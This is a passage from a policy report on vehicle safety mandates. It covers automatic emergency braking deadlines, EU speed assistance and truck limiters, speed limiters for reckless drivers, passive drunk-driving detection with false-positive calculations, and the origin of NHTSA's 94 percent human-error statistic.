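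Neither of Chase's comparisons shows that ordinary cars can meet the standard by 2029. "Some form of AEB" includes systems that would pass only the pledge's low-speed tests, and a driverless taxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car. Her stronger point is that delay would lead to more deaths. If NHTSA's 2024 forecast is right, building vehicles without the improvements for two more years would lead to about 720 additional deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The actual number would probably be lower, because manufacturers are already improving their systems and some will meet the standard early. NHTSA's announcement contains no estimate of the deaths delay would cause, unlike its reply to the request to delay the stability control rule.

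NHTSA may change the requirements as well as the deadline. It has asked for comments and data on whether the requirements are practicable, how often systems brake without cause and what risks that creates. These were the manufacturers' main objections in 2024, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has urged the agency not to weaken the requirements in response. The government's July 2026 list of planned rules classified the changes as deregulatory, which could help the Department of Transportation meet the administration's demand to remove ten regulations for each new one, according to the law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

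### Europe and heavy trucks

The European Union made AEB standard on new cars in 2022, according to Streetsblog USA's *feds propose automatic braking rule but its not strong enough advocates warn* (2023). The same law also required systems such as lane keeping, drowsiness detection and speed assistance. The League of American Bicyclists supported the US proposal but complained that its tests left out cyclists. The final standard also leaves them out, covering only vehicles and pedestrians.

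European countries apply a United Nations regulation on AEB in cars and vans, No. 152. When it took effect in 2020, it required systems to work at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 miles per hour). The United States has required AEB later than Europe but at much higher speeds, which is one reason a car that complies in Europe may fail the US tests.

The United States still does not require AEB on heavy trucks. NHTSA (2023) proposed a requirement for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, jointly with the agency that regulates trucking companies. Trucks already required to have stability control would have to comply first, about three years after a final rule, and others would follow. The proposal would also require truck operators to keep AEB and stability control on while driving.

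The two agencies later decided to issue a supplemental proposal, which they can do when they have substantially changed a rule or let considerable time pass. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026) reported a target date of July 2026. The supplemental proposal was still pending in that month's list of planned rules, three years after the original proposal.

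## Speed limiters: rules that leave drivers an override and rules that do not

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car since July 2024. ISA works out the local speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car to that limit, but drivers can override it or switch it off. Heavy trucks in the EU must have a limiter that holds them to 90 kilometers per hour (56 mph), which drivers cannot override or switch off. The United States proposed a similar rule for trucks in 2016 and dropped it in 2025, but Virginia courts can now order limiters for people convicted of reckless driving.

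The truck device is a fixed limiter, which caps a vehicle at one speed on every road, so it does not stop a truck from driving through a village at 90 km/h. ISA can respond to the village's lower limit because it reads signs with a camera, looks up the limit on a digital map, or combines the two, but these methods can also give it the wrong limit.

### The European rule for cars

ISA became compulsory for new vehicle types on July 6, 2022, and for all new vehicles two years later, according to the Council of the EU (2021). The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Every system must display the limit when the driver exceeds it, and manufacturers can then choose among four responses:

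| Response | How it begins | How it ends if the driver keeps speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then sound | Flashing within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound stops within 5 seconds |
| Light, then pedal | Flashing within 1.5 seconds, pedal vibrates or pushes back after 3 to 6 | Pedal feedback stops within 12 seconds |
| Pedal alone | Pedal pushes back within 1.5 seconds | Stops within 20 seconds |
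| Speed control | Engine power falls within 1.5 seconds | Driver presses the accelerator harder |

The first three are warning systems. A driver who holds 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may hear five seconds of beeping, then nothing until, for example, the car drops below the limit or enters a slower zone.

Speed control is a mild intervention. In cars and light vans it may also use the brakes, but it may not slow the vehicle at more than about 0.3 g. Drivers must be able to override it without flooring the accelerator. They can also turn the system off, but like electronic stability control, it comes back on the next time they start the car.

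The European Commission justified the override on the grounds that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) could not always identify the limit, because signs may be missing, damaged or ambiguous. The driver therefore had to remain responsible, and ISA would be a "best-effort" aid. In explaining the rule, the Commission described the driver as "always in full control" of the vehicle's speed.

That is a good reason for an override, but it does not explain why a beep should be enough. The Commission argued that some kinds of feedback would not suit every vehicle and that the permitted kinds should be comparably safe and effective. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) disputed this and predicted that drivers would turn off systems that beeped. In a letter published by ETSC, a coalition objected that no research supported the delayed sound warning. Carmakers also had an alternative in systems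 that cut engine power, which had been on sale since 2015, according to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

The safety groups had the better evidence. Carsten (2016), of the University of Leeds, estimated that ISA would reduce injury accidents in Great Britain by 2.7 percent if it only advised the driver, and by 12 percent if it limited the speed but allowed an override.

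### Trials and forecasts

The best account of how people drive with an overridable limiter is *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008), which reports on a British trial. The researchers fitted limiters to 20 cars and collected full data from 79 drivers, who each used one of the cars for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by flooring the accelerator.

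With the limiter on, people drove less of their distance above the speed limit on every type of road except those with a 20 mph limit, and the highest speeds fell most. These improvements generally did not last after the limiter was turned off. Drivers overrode it most on 70 mph roads. Young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others did. An overridable system therefore loses some of its effect on the drivers who most need to slow down.

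Participants in the trial generally felt safer with ISA, but less safe when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic. Even so, 56 percent approved of making all drivers use it. Some participants had answered newspaper advertisements, so they may have been more open to the idea than most motorists.

Forecasts of lives saved are less certain. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that fitting every vehicle with a limiter that drivers could not override would prevent 20 percent of injury accidents and 37 percent of fatal ones. The EU's forecast covered its whole package of vehicle safety measures, including ISA. *The importance of the GSR for the future of vehicle safety* (2018), by the British transport research company TRL, estimated that the package would prevent 24,794 deaths over 16 years and that its benefits would be 1.27 times its costs.

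In a later TRL study, *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies*, Seidl, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects of each measure separately if Great Britain adopted the EU's requirements. They forecast that ISA would prevent 5,505 deaths and serious injuries from 2025 to 2039, the most of any of the 19 technologies and nearly three times as many as AEB for vehicles. ISA's benefits would be 6.6 times its costs.

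This evidence is much weaker than the crash records behind the US stability control rule. Carsten started with changes in speed and used published models to estimate their effect on crash risk. The models are based on real crashes, but the estimates also depend on how often drivers leave ISA on and obey it.

### Accuracy and switching off

To be approved in Europe, a system must identify the correct speed limit over at least 90 percent of a test drive of up to 400 kilometers, and over at least 80 percent of the distance on each of three types of road. Measuring by distance hides errors where limits change. Suppose the speed limit changes 40 times on a 100-mile route, and the system misses ten of those changes for half a mile each. It would be right for 95 percent of the distance but at only 75 percent of the changes.

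Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, found a gap like this in road tests of three cars, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*:

| | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 (best) | 98.4 percent | 90.3 percent |
| MG ZS (worst) | 91.3 percent | 74.3 percent |

All three cars at times displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such errors could cause harsh braking or acceleration in cars whose cruise control follows the detected limit. The sample is small, although Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10 percent of those in new cars. IoTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) reported the findings in June. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, has also made its tests harder. Its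 old route was 100 kilometers long, but since 2026 it has driven each model more than 2,000 kilometers in at least three countries, according to its *On-road driving*.

Survey figures differ widely on how many drivers switch ISA off. In January 2025, 46 percent of British drivers who had speed assistance said they turned it off at least some of the time, according to Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*. Britain has not adopted the EU requirement, but most cars sold there use the same software. In a March 2025 survey by the road safety charity Brake, 10.9 percent said they had switched it off. The gap may be smaller than it looks if Brake's figure includes people whose cars do not have ISA.

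Data from the cars would answer the question. The EU rule requires manufacturers to report how much of the time drivers have ISA switched on and how often they override it. It also called for an assessment by the end of 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The Commission plans to evaluate the whole vehicle safety law in 2027, according to ETSC (2026).

### Fixed limiters on trucks

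Europe's 90 km/h limiter applies to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt some electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes. Their batteries can take them over 3.5 tonnes even when they do the same work as lighter diesel vans. ETSC's *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) opposes the exemption because a heavier van hits with more force, whether it is electric or diesel.

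An EU advisory committee, the EESC (2026), reported the Commission's view that the effect on safety would probably be neutral. Vans exceed 90 km/h only on motorways and roads between towns, which have few pedestrians and cyclists, and they have intelligent speed assistance (ISA). But ISA is a poor replacement for a fixed limiter because the driver can switch it off.

In the United States, the campaign for truck speed limiters began within the industry. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), whose members include many large fleets, and the safety group Road Safe America petitioned for a 68 mph cap on trucks over 26,000 pounds, according to FleetOwner. Ten carriers, including Schneider National, also filed a petition. In 2016 NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed requiring limiters and asked for comments on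 caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph.

FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), the notice that ended the proposal, includes its estimated benefits and costs. A 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, and another $848 million in fuel and emissions. Annual costs ranged from $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the speed chosen. The lowest estimate of total benefits at 65 mph therefore matched the highest cost estimate for any speed.

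But the agencies had counted only the effect of making crashes less severe. A truck slowed from 75 to 65 mph has 25 percent less kinetic energy. The agencies had no estimate of how many crashes the cap would prevent, or how many it would cause by making trucks slower than the cars around them.

That second possibility was the most common objection from individual drivers. They feared that motorists would take risks to get past slow trucks, and that two limited trucks would block the road while one passed the other. If a truck limited to 66 mph had to gain 240 feet to safely pass one limited to 65 mph, it would need about two and three-quarter minutes and three miles of road. IIHS, which supported the proposal, replied that trucks and cars already travel at different speeds.

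Independent truckers had a financial reason to object. Many drivers earn by the mile, and in ten hours a truck covers 750 miles at 75 mph but 650 at 65. Their trade group, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), also argued that limiters would increase fatigue and congestion. Many fleets already limited speed through their trucks' engine computers, partly to save fuel, so a federal cap would cost them little and would slow their faster competitors. Yet UPS, despite its large fleet, raised concerns about merging and passing. ATA and Road Safe America later asked for a 70 mph cap on trucks with AEB and similar technology.

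In 2022 FMCSA announced that it would continue with the rule. More than 15,000 comments opposed it and about 300 offered some support. These counts show how well the opponents had organized, but they don't measure public opinion. The agencies withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Trucking Dive reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote, "We want D.C. bureaucrats OUT of your trucks."

The agencies' strongest reason was the lack of an estimate of how many crashes limiters would cause and prevent. They also argued that AEB might prevent many of the same crashes. This is less convincing, because the United States still does not require AEB on heavy trucks, and a truck at 75 mph needs a third more distance to stop than one at 65. Finally, they objected that a federal cap would undercut the states. More than half of states allow speeds over 68 mph on some roads, and a fixed limiter would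 have stopped truckers from driving at speeds that were legal there.

### Correcting errors and blocking choices

Drivers almost never want to hit a stopped car, so AEB usually does what the driver would have done with more warning. Some speeding is also accidental, as when a driver misses a sign, and a beep can correct it. But much of it is deliberate. About half of US drivers admitted to having driven at least 15 mph over the limit in the past month, according to Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024). Speeding contributed to more than 12,000 US traffic deaths in 2022, over a quarter of the total. A warning gives deliberate speeders no new information, and a limiter without an override would stop them from doing what they chose to do.

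Drivers seem to treat speed assistance and emergency braking differently. In the Which? survey, 46 percent of users sometimes switched off speed assistance, and 34 percent sometimes switched off emergency braking. A German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, described in ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), found the same pattern. Trans.info gives the shares as 16 percent for speed assistance and 5 percent for emergency braking. But 56 percent of the truck drivers did not regularly use lane-keeping assistance, which does not stop drivers from doing anything most of them care about doing. Annoyance and mistrust can therefore lead people to switch a system off even when it is designed to correct an error.

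This difference helps explain why the EU could require ISA only in a weak form, while the US standard for AEB forbids a dedicated off switch. It also helps explain why American legislators have found it easier to impose limiters on a small group of drivers who have already broken the law.

### Limiters for repeat offenders

The District of Columbia passed the first US law requiring ISA for high-risk drivers, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). Virginia became the first state to put such a law fully into effect, on July 1, 2026. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver floored the accelerator and an alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. In a European car with speed control, pressing the pedal that hard would have overridden the system.

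Virginia's law covers people convicted of reckless driving. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) reported that courts would have to order a speed limiter for anyone caught driving over 100 mph, but Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, says judges can choose whether to order one. Repeat offenders with enough demerit points can accept a limiter instead of losing their license.

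Washington State's speed limiter law takes effect in January 2029 and allows three overrides a month, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. A small allowance lets a driver speed up in an emergency without making the limiter optional. New York has enacted a speed limiter law for drivers caught speeding 16 times in 12 months in New York City, and Maryland has passed a speed limiter law too.

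Supporters argue that the limiter gives offenders more freedom. An Arizona bill would let some drivers choose between the device and losing their license. Its Republican sponsor, Quang Nguyen, told a hearing that the bill was not about "Big Brother" installing a device, but about "Big Brother already removing the privilege to drive," Land Line reported. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets (2026) stresses that these laws do not restrict law-abiding drivers, an argument that would not work for a limiter on every car.

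Evidence on offenders is still lacking because Virginia's program is only months old. The closest American result comes from New York City's own vehicles, where a pilot program reduced instances of speeding by 64 percent, according to Nolo's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Laws*. City employees driving work vehicles are not much like people convicted of driving at 100 mph, who can also borrow a car without a limiter.

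Emily Gallagher, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, told Governing that the aim was to get drivers to change their behavior, not to punish them. In the British trial, most of the improvement disappeared within a month of switching the limiter off, so there is little reason to expect a lasting change. The benefit may depend on how long the device stays in the car. New York requires the device for at least one year for a first offense, two for a second within ten years and three for a third within 15, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*.

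## Cars that detect impaired drivers: the 2021 US requirement

The November 2021 infrastructure law that ordered the AEB standard also ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. This technology would go into every new passenger vehicle, unlike Virginia's speed limiters, which go only into the cars of convicted drivers. The rule was due in November 2024, but according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), NHTSA had still not issued it as of late October 2026.

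Impaired driving is a much larger problem than those that train control or pedestrian AEB address. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all US traffic deaths. But as with AEB, harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a very accurate sensor could stop more sober drivers than drunk ones.

### What section 24220 orders

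NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a request for public comment that precedes a formal proposal, explains the provision, section 24220 of the law. NHTSA may require a system that monitors how a person drives, a system that checks whether blood alcohol has reached the limit of 0.08 grams per deciliter, or a combination. The system must work accurately and "passively," which NHTSA takes to mean without any deliberate action by the people in the car, so a device that drivers have to blow into would not qualify.

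NHTSA may issue the rule only if it is practicable, objective and necessary for safety, the usual legal test for a vehicle safety standard. If a standard cannot yet meet that test, the agency may take up to three more years, until November 2027, and must explain the delay to Congress every year. If it has still issued no rule by November 2031, it must report the barriers to Congress and recommend ways to remove them. The requirement is therefore weaker than the one for AEB, which NHTSA can postpone but not drop.

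Whether a safety standard is "practicable" depends partly on public acceptance. A federal appeals court wrote that a system would hardly be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it." Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but it does not forbid owners from doing so.

### Breath, touch, eyes and steering

| Method | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
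|---|---|---|
| Breath sensor | Alcohol and carbon dioxide in the air near the driver | Mouthwash, hand sanitizer or a passenger's breath may mislead it |
| Touch sensor | Infrared light reflected from inside the skin | Gloves may block it, and a sober passenger could touch it instead |
| Camera | Gaze, eyelid closure, pupil size and head position | Drowsy drivers can look drunk, and drunk drivers can look attentive |
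| Driving data | Steering, speed and position in the lane | It works only once the car is moving, and automated steering can hide weaving |

The leading breath and touch sensors come from the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a research program that NHTSA and a carmakers' coalition began in 2008. A passive breath sensor measures breath that has mixed with the air in the car, so it uses carbon dioxide to work out how diluted the breath is. If exhaled breath contains 4 percent carbon dioxide and the sensor measures 0.4 percentage points more than ordinary air contains, the sample is one-tenth breath, and the computer multiplies the alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten, which helps explain why passive sensing is harder than having a driver blow into a tube.

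The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into a finger or palm. The reflected light varies with the chemicals in the skin, including alcohol. A touch sensor in the start button or steering wheel could count as passive, because the driver has to touch those anyway.

Neither the breath sensor nor the touch sensor is ready. In July 2023, NHTSA expected designs for a mass-produced breath sensor by 2024 and a touch sensor by 2025. In December 2024, it reported that the breath sensor would be available by the end of 2025 and that carmakers would need another 18 to 24 months to build it into vehicles. NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, gives no new date. Several states are testing a version of the breath sensor in government vehicles, but it requires the driver to direct a puff of breath at it.

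Cameras that watch the driver are already common in cars with driver assistance, but most are meant to detect drowsiness and inattention. In NHTSA's research with a University of Iowa driving simulator, software that relied mainly on vehicle data was good at identifying drunk drivers but in rare cases classified drowsy drivers as drunk. The distinction matters because a warning can prompt a drowsy driver to take a break but can't make a drunk driver sober. A review for NHTSA of 331 monitoring systems found none on the market that could detect alcohol impairment during driving. By February 2026, the agency knew of one announced plan to put such a camera system into production cars.

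### The false-positive calculation

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, according to NHTSA's 2026 report, which also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has an alcohol-impaired driver.

Suppose every car had a system that caught every impaired driver but also wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000:

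(622,000,000 − 348,000) × 0.001 ≈ 622,000 sober trips stopped per day

The system would stop 348,000 impaired drivers on the same day, so 64 percent of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Other error rates give these results:

| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Number per day | Sober share of all stopped drivers | For a sober driver making three trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 million | 95 percent | 11 times a year |
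| 1 in 1,000 | 622,000 | 64 percent | About once a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 15 percent | Once in 9 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,200 | 2 percent | Once in 91 years |

NHTSA warned that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. If that accuracy applies to each trip, the estimate is too low, because a 0.1 percent error rate over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors. The agency knew of no technology whose makers claimed accuracy close to 99.9 percent.

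Real errors would affect some drivers more than others. Suppose a sensor's blood alcohol readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01. A driver at 0.06, which is under the legal limit in most states, would get a reading of 0.08 or more about 2 percent of the time, while a driver who had drunk nothing would almost never get one. Camera errors might instead repeatedly affect the same people, such as those with facial differences or chronic illnesses.

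### What error rate would be tolerable

NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but a benefit-cost calculation supports a lenient standard. In the law, Congress cited an IIHS estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, according to Distillery Trail's *Infrastructure Bill Requires Technology to End Drunk Driving by 2026*. At the department's current value of $14.2 million per life, preventing those deaths would be worth about $133 billion a year. A system that wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000 would make 227 million wrongful stops a year. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, it would still be worthwhile if the average wrongful stop did less than about $590 of harm. A ten-minute wait for a second test would do most people far less harm than that, though a missed shift or a delayed trip to a hospital could do more.

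The estimate of 9,400 lives saved is high. It equals 93 percent of the 10,142 people who died in crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers in 2019, so nearly every car would need the technology, and it would have to work almost perfectly. If it prevented half as many deaths, the break-even cost would fall to about $290 per stop.

Public acceptance probably sets a stricter limit. Many people would look for a way to disable a system that wrongly kept their car from starting about once a year. A more realistic target is one such error in 100,000 trips, or roughly one in a driver's lifetime.

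NHTSA has suggested two ways to reduce errors. One is to begin with a limit of 0.15, because a sensor would be very unlikely to misread a driver who had drunk only a little as being over it. Nearly two-thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a level at least that high. The other is to combine an alcohol sensor with a camera. Suppose each wrongly flagged 1 percent of sober drivers and caught 90 percent of impaired ones, and their mistakes were independent. A car that acted only when both agreed would then stop one sober driver in 10,000 and catch 81 percent of impaired ones.

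The tolerable error rate also depends on what the car does when it detects impairment. A mistaken warning is only a minor inconvenience to a sober driver, so a system that only warns could make many more errors than one that restricts driving. But a drunk driver may ignore a warning or drive more recklessly because of it, and a warning alone would probably not satisfy the 2021 law, which requires the car to "prevent or limit" driving.

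Slowing the car to a low speed would let a driver wrongly identified as impaired get home from a side street, but it could be dangerous on a highway. Stopping a moving car requires the most accurate detection, because other vehicles may hit it, as happens when automatic brakes engage by mistake. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer but requires a car that can change lanes by itself.

Preventing a car from starting avoids these dangers but can create others. NHTSA gave the examples of a person stranded late at night and a drunk camper who needs to escape a wildfire. It asked whether cars should have an emergency override, perhaps with a speed limit, and how to keep drivers from using it routinely.

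### Evidence from ignition interlocks

Courts and states already require many convicted drunk drivers to use an ignition interlock. The driver blows into the device, which keeps the car from starting if it detects alcohol above a preset level, usually 0.02. Forty-four states require interlocks for repeat offenders, those with very high alcohol levels, or all offenders.

NHTSA considers interlocks proven for this group. Its 2010 evaluation of New Mexico's program found that interlocks can reduce repeat offenses if enough offenders have them. A 2021 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* found that interlock laws, especially those covering all offenders, reduced the number of alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes.

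These results show that blocking the car can prevent drunk driving, but they don't show that a passive sensor would work for everyone. An interlock takes a direct breath sample and, because its limit is low, only has to detect a little alcohol. Since a driver may legally have had a drink, a passive system has to distinguish a blood alcohol level of 0.07 from 0.09, using a much poorer sample.

Offenders also drive drunk more often than other people, which makes false positives less of a problem. If an offender would otherwise drive drunk on one trip in 50, and a device stopped one sober trip in 1,000, about 95 percent of the trips it blocked would have been drunk ones. In the whole population, that share would be 36 percent.

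Interlock programs depend on supervision. In a 2015 report on 28 states, NHTSA found that high use required strong incentives, monitoring and penalties for people who did not comply. Offenders accept the inconvenience because they may otherwise lose their license, but other drivers have no such reason to put up with a device that makes mistakes.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The provision began as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, named after a Michigan family, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, one of its main supporters, argues in *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* that every month of delay means more than 1,000 preventable deaths. Drunk driving kills about that many people each month, so the claim holds only if the technology would prevent all of those deaths.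 The deaths caused by a month's delay would also be spread over the lifetimes of the cars built without the technology.

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch," a term that suggests someone outside the car could turn it off. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the rumor that such switches will arrive in 2027. The law's definition covers detecting impairment and limiting driving, and does not mention remote control. But the law requires a car that can keep its owner from driving. Fix's objection that errors could strand sober drivers applies even without a remote switch, and NHTSA's figures support it.

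The privacy objection is easier to answer. Streetsblog USA's *Experts urge feds to get impaired driving tech right* (2024) says that monitoring cameras generally work like sensors and do not store images. The law does not guarantee this practice, however, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* notes that the statute leaves many details to the Department of Transportation. NHTSA has asked whether it should forbid some kinds of recording, which would make the current practice mandatory.

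Carmakers have mainly questioned whether the technology works. Before Congress passed the law, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that the ability of driver monitoring to identify people who function well while drunk was "unknown, but likely poor." The group was more hopeful about sensors that measure alcohol directly. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the provision also raises unsettled questions about manufacturers' liability.

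Drunk driving, like speeding, is often a deliberate choice, but far fewer people defend it. Still, NHTSA has received letters claiming a right to drive drunk. In a fairly small survey by Johns Hopkins researchers, 63.4 percent of respondents supported the law, and 64.9 percent agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop drivers over the legal limit. The second question did not mention that the sensor could stop sober drivers by mistake, so the result does not show how many such mistakes people would accept.

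### Votes in Congress and NHTSA's latest report

On January 22, 2026, the House rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have barred NHTSA from spending that year's funds on the provision. The vote was 164 to 268, according to House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Fifty-seven Republicans joined nearly all Democrats in opposing it, as Tennant (2026), in *House Kills Massie’s Anti-“Kill Switch” Amendment, Imperiling Drivers’ Safety and Freedom*, reported. In July another Republican, Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, was promoting a bill to repeal the requirement, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

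The provision's sponsors have pressed NHTSA to advance the rule. In *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, Dingell and Lujan (2025) reminded the agency's administrator that he had told senators he would make it a priority.

In its February 2026 report, NHTSA said it was committed to issuing the rule but gave no date. The agency lacks a compliance test as well as sufficiently accurate technology. Manufacturers must be able to know in advance whether a car will pass, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. But it cannot study how the sensors perform in production cars, because no production car has them.

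If NHTSA took the full extension and issued a rule in November 2027, manufacturers would have two to three years to comply, according to Streetsblog USA's *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is within reach* (2023). The first cars required to have the technology would then appear in late 2029 or 2030. IIHS plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding information about them to its ratings. Either step could encourage carmakers to install the technology before a rule requires it.

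## What evidence and politics the mandates shared

Lawmakers have had very different reasons for requiring machines to override human operators, and sometimes little evidence. The table compares the main cases, along with a US speed limiter rule for trucks that regulators proposed and then dropped.

| | Triggering event | Evidence at the time | Forecast benefit and cost | Who objected or had to pay | What the operator may override | Status, December 2026 |
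|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control (PTC) | Chatsworth collision, 2008 (25 deaths) | NTSB investigations; a count of 728 preventable accidents | $674 million in safety benefits, $13.2 billion in costs over 20 years | Railroads, Bush administration | Crews can disconnect it but must slow down and report it | Working on all required track since 2020 |
| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | Cerritos collision, 1986 (82 deaths) | Staged tests; trial flights on two airliners | A later estimate: one-fifth the risk of a mid-air collision | Airlines; private pilots who needed new equipment | Pilots must obey unless that would endanger the aircraft | Compulsory on airliners worldwide |
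| Electronic stability control (ESC) | Years of rollover deaths; Firestone tire recall, 2000 | Crash records; a simulator experiment | 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year for $985 million a year | Some parts suppliers and drivers | Many drivers can switch it off until the next start | On new light vehicles since 2011 |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | No single disaster; carmakers' pledge, 2016 | Track tests and wide use; the largest crash study came later | At least 362 lives a year; carmakers disputed the cost | Carmakers | Pressing the accelerator often cancels it; the standard bans a dedicated off switch | Due in 2029; NHTSA has proposed 2031 |
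| Speed assistance in EU cars | No single disaster | A British trial with 79 drivers; models linking speed to crashes | Benefits 1.27 times costs for the EU's whole safety package | Safety groups, which wanted a stronger version | Drivers can override it or switch it off | On all new cars since 2024 |
| US truck speed limiters | Petitions from trucking companies and a safety group, 2006 | Estimates of crash severity, but not of crashes prevented | 63 to 214 lives a year at 65 mph; $209 million to $1.56 billion a year | Independent truckers | Nothing | Withdrawn in 2025 |
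| Impaired-driver detection | Campaign against drunk driving | Success of interlocks for offenders; no accurate passive sensor | About 9,400 lives a year; cost unknown | Some House Republicans; carmakers doubted the technology | Undecided | No rule |

### Where the 94 percent figure comes from

On the railroads, the NTSB's accident investigators argued that the operator was the hazard. Debates about cars have often relied instead on a single statistic, the claim that human error causes 94 percent of US crashes.

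The number comes from a two-page memo, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, and the agency weighted this sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they identified the event that led to the first impact, such as a car drifting out of its lane. They then normally assigned one "critical reason," which NHTSA defines as the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the causal chain:

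| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94 percent |
| Vehicle | 2 percent |
| Environment | 2 percent |
| Unknown | 2 percent |

Failures to notice something, for example because of distraction, made up 41 percent of the drivers' share. Bad decisions, such as taking a curve too fast, made up 33 percent. Poor control of the car accounted for 11 percent, sleep and similar lapses for 7 percent, and other errors for the rest.

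NHTSA wrote in the memo that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor an assignment of fault. For example, a driver coming off a double shift might enter an unlit curve too fast, on worn tires, where the warning sign fell down years ago. The critical reason would be "too fast for the curve," a driver error. A night's sleep, new tires or a new sign might each have prevented the crash, but the 94 percent figure would still include it.

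The method rarely identifies other causes. Investigators named road design as the critical reason in about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. A road design that encourages speeding is rarely the last failure before a crash, because it is in place before the driver speeds. The investigators also inspected only the outside of the vehicles, so they could easily miss a fault in the engine or steering. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the memo's figures in testimony against vehicle safety inspections.

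Similar figures appeared long before the memo. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, traces one to a 1979 study that found driver error contributed to 92.6 percent of accidents. Stanford CIS (2013), a law school center, lists a 1980 British study that attributed 95 percent of crashes mainly to drivers, pedestrians or impairment, and a 2001 American study that found driver error in 99 percent. NHTSA officials were already using a figure of 93 percent. These studies found that people make mistakes before nearly all crashes, but they do not establish what would best prevent the crashes.

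### The objections

Public citations of the memo soon omitted the caveat. According to *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, an Associated Press story carried by TTNews, state agencies and the US Department of Transportation presented the memo as showing that 94 percent of serious crashes were due to human error, often while promoting automated vehicles. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) quoted NHTSA's own caveat against the claim.

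In January 2022 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the department's continued use of the figure "dangerous." She argued that it placed all responsibility on the driver and relieved everyone else of it, including the department. Auto safety groups had made a similar complaint in a letter to the transportation secretary the month before. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days of Homendy's remarks, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

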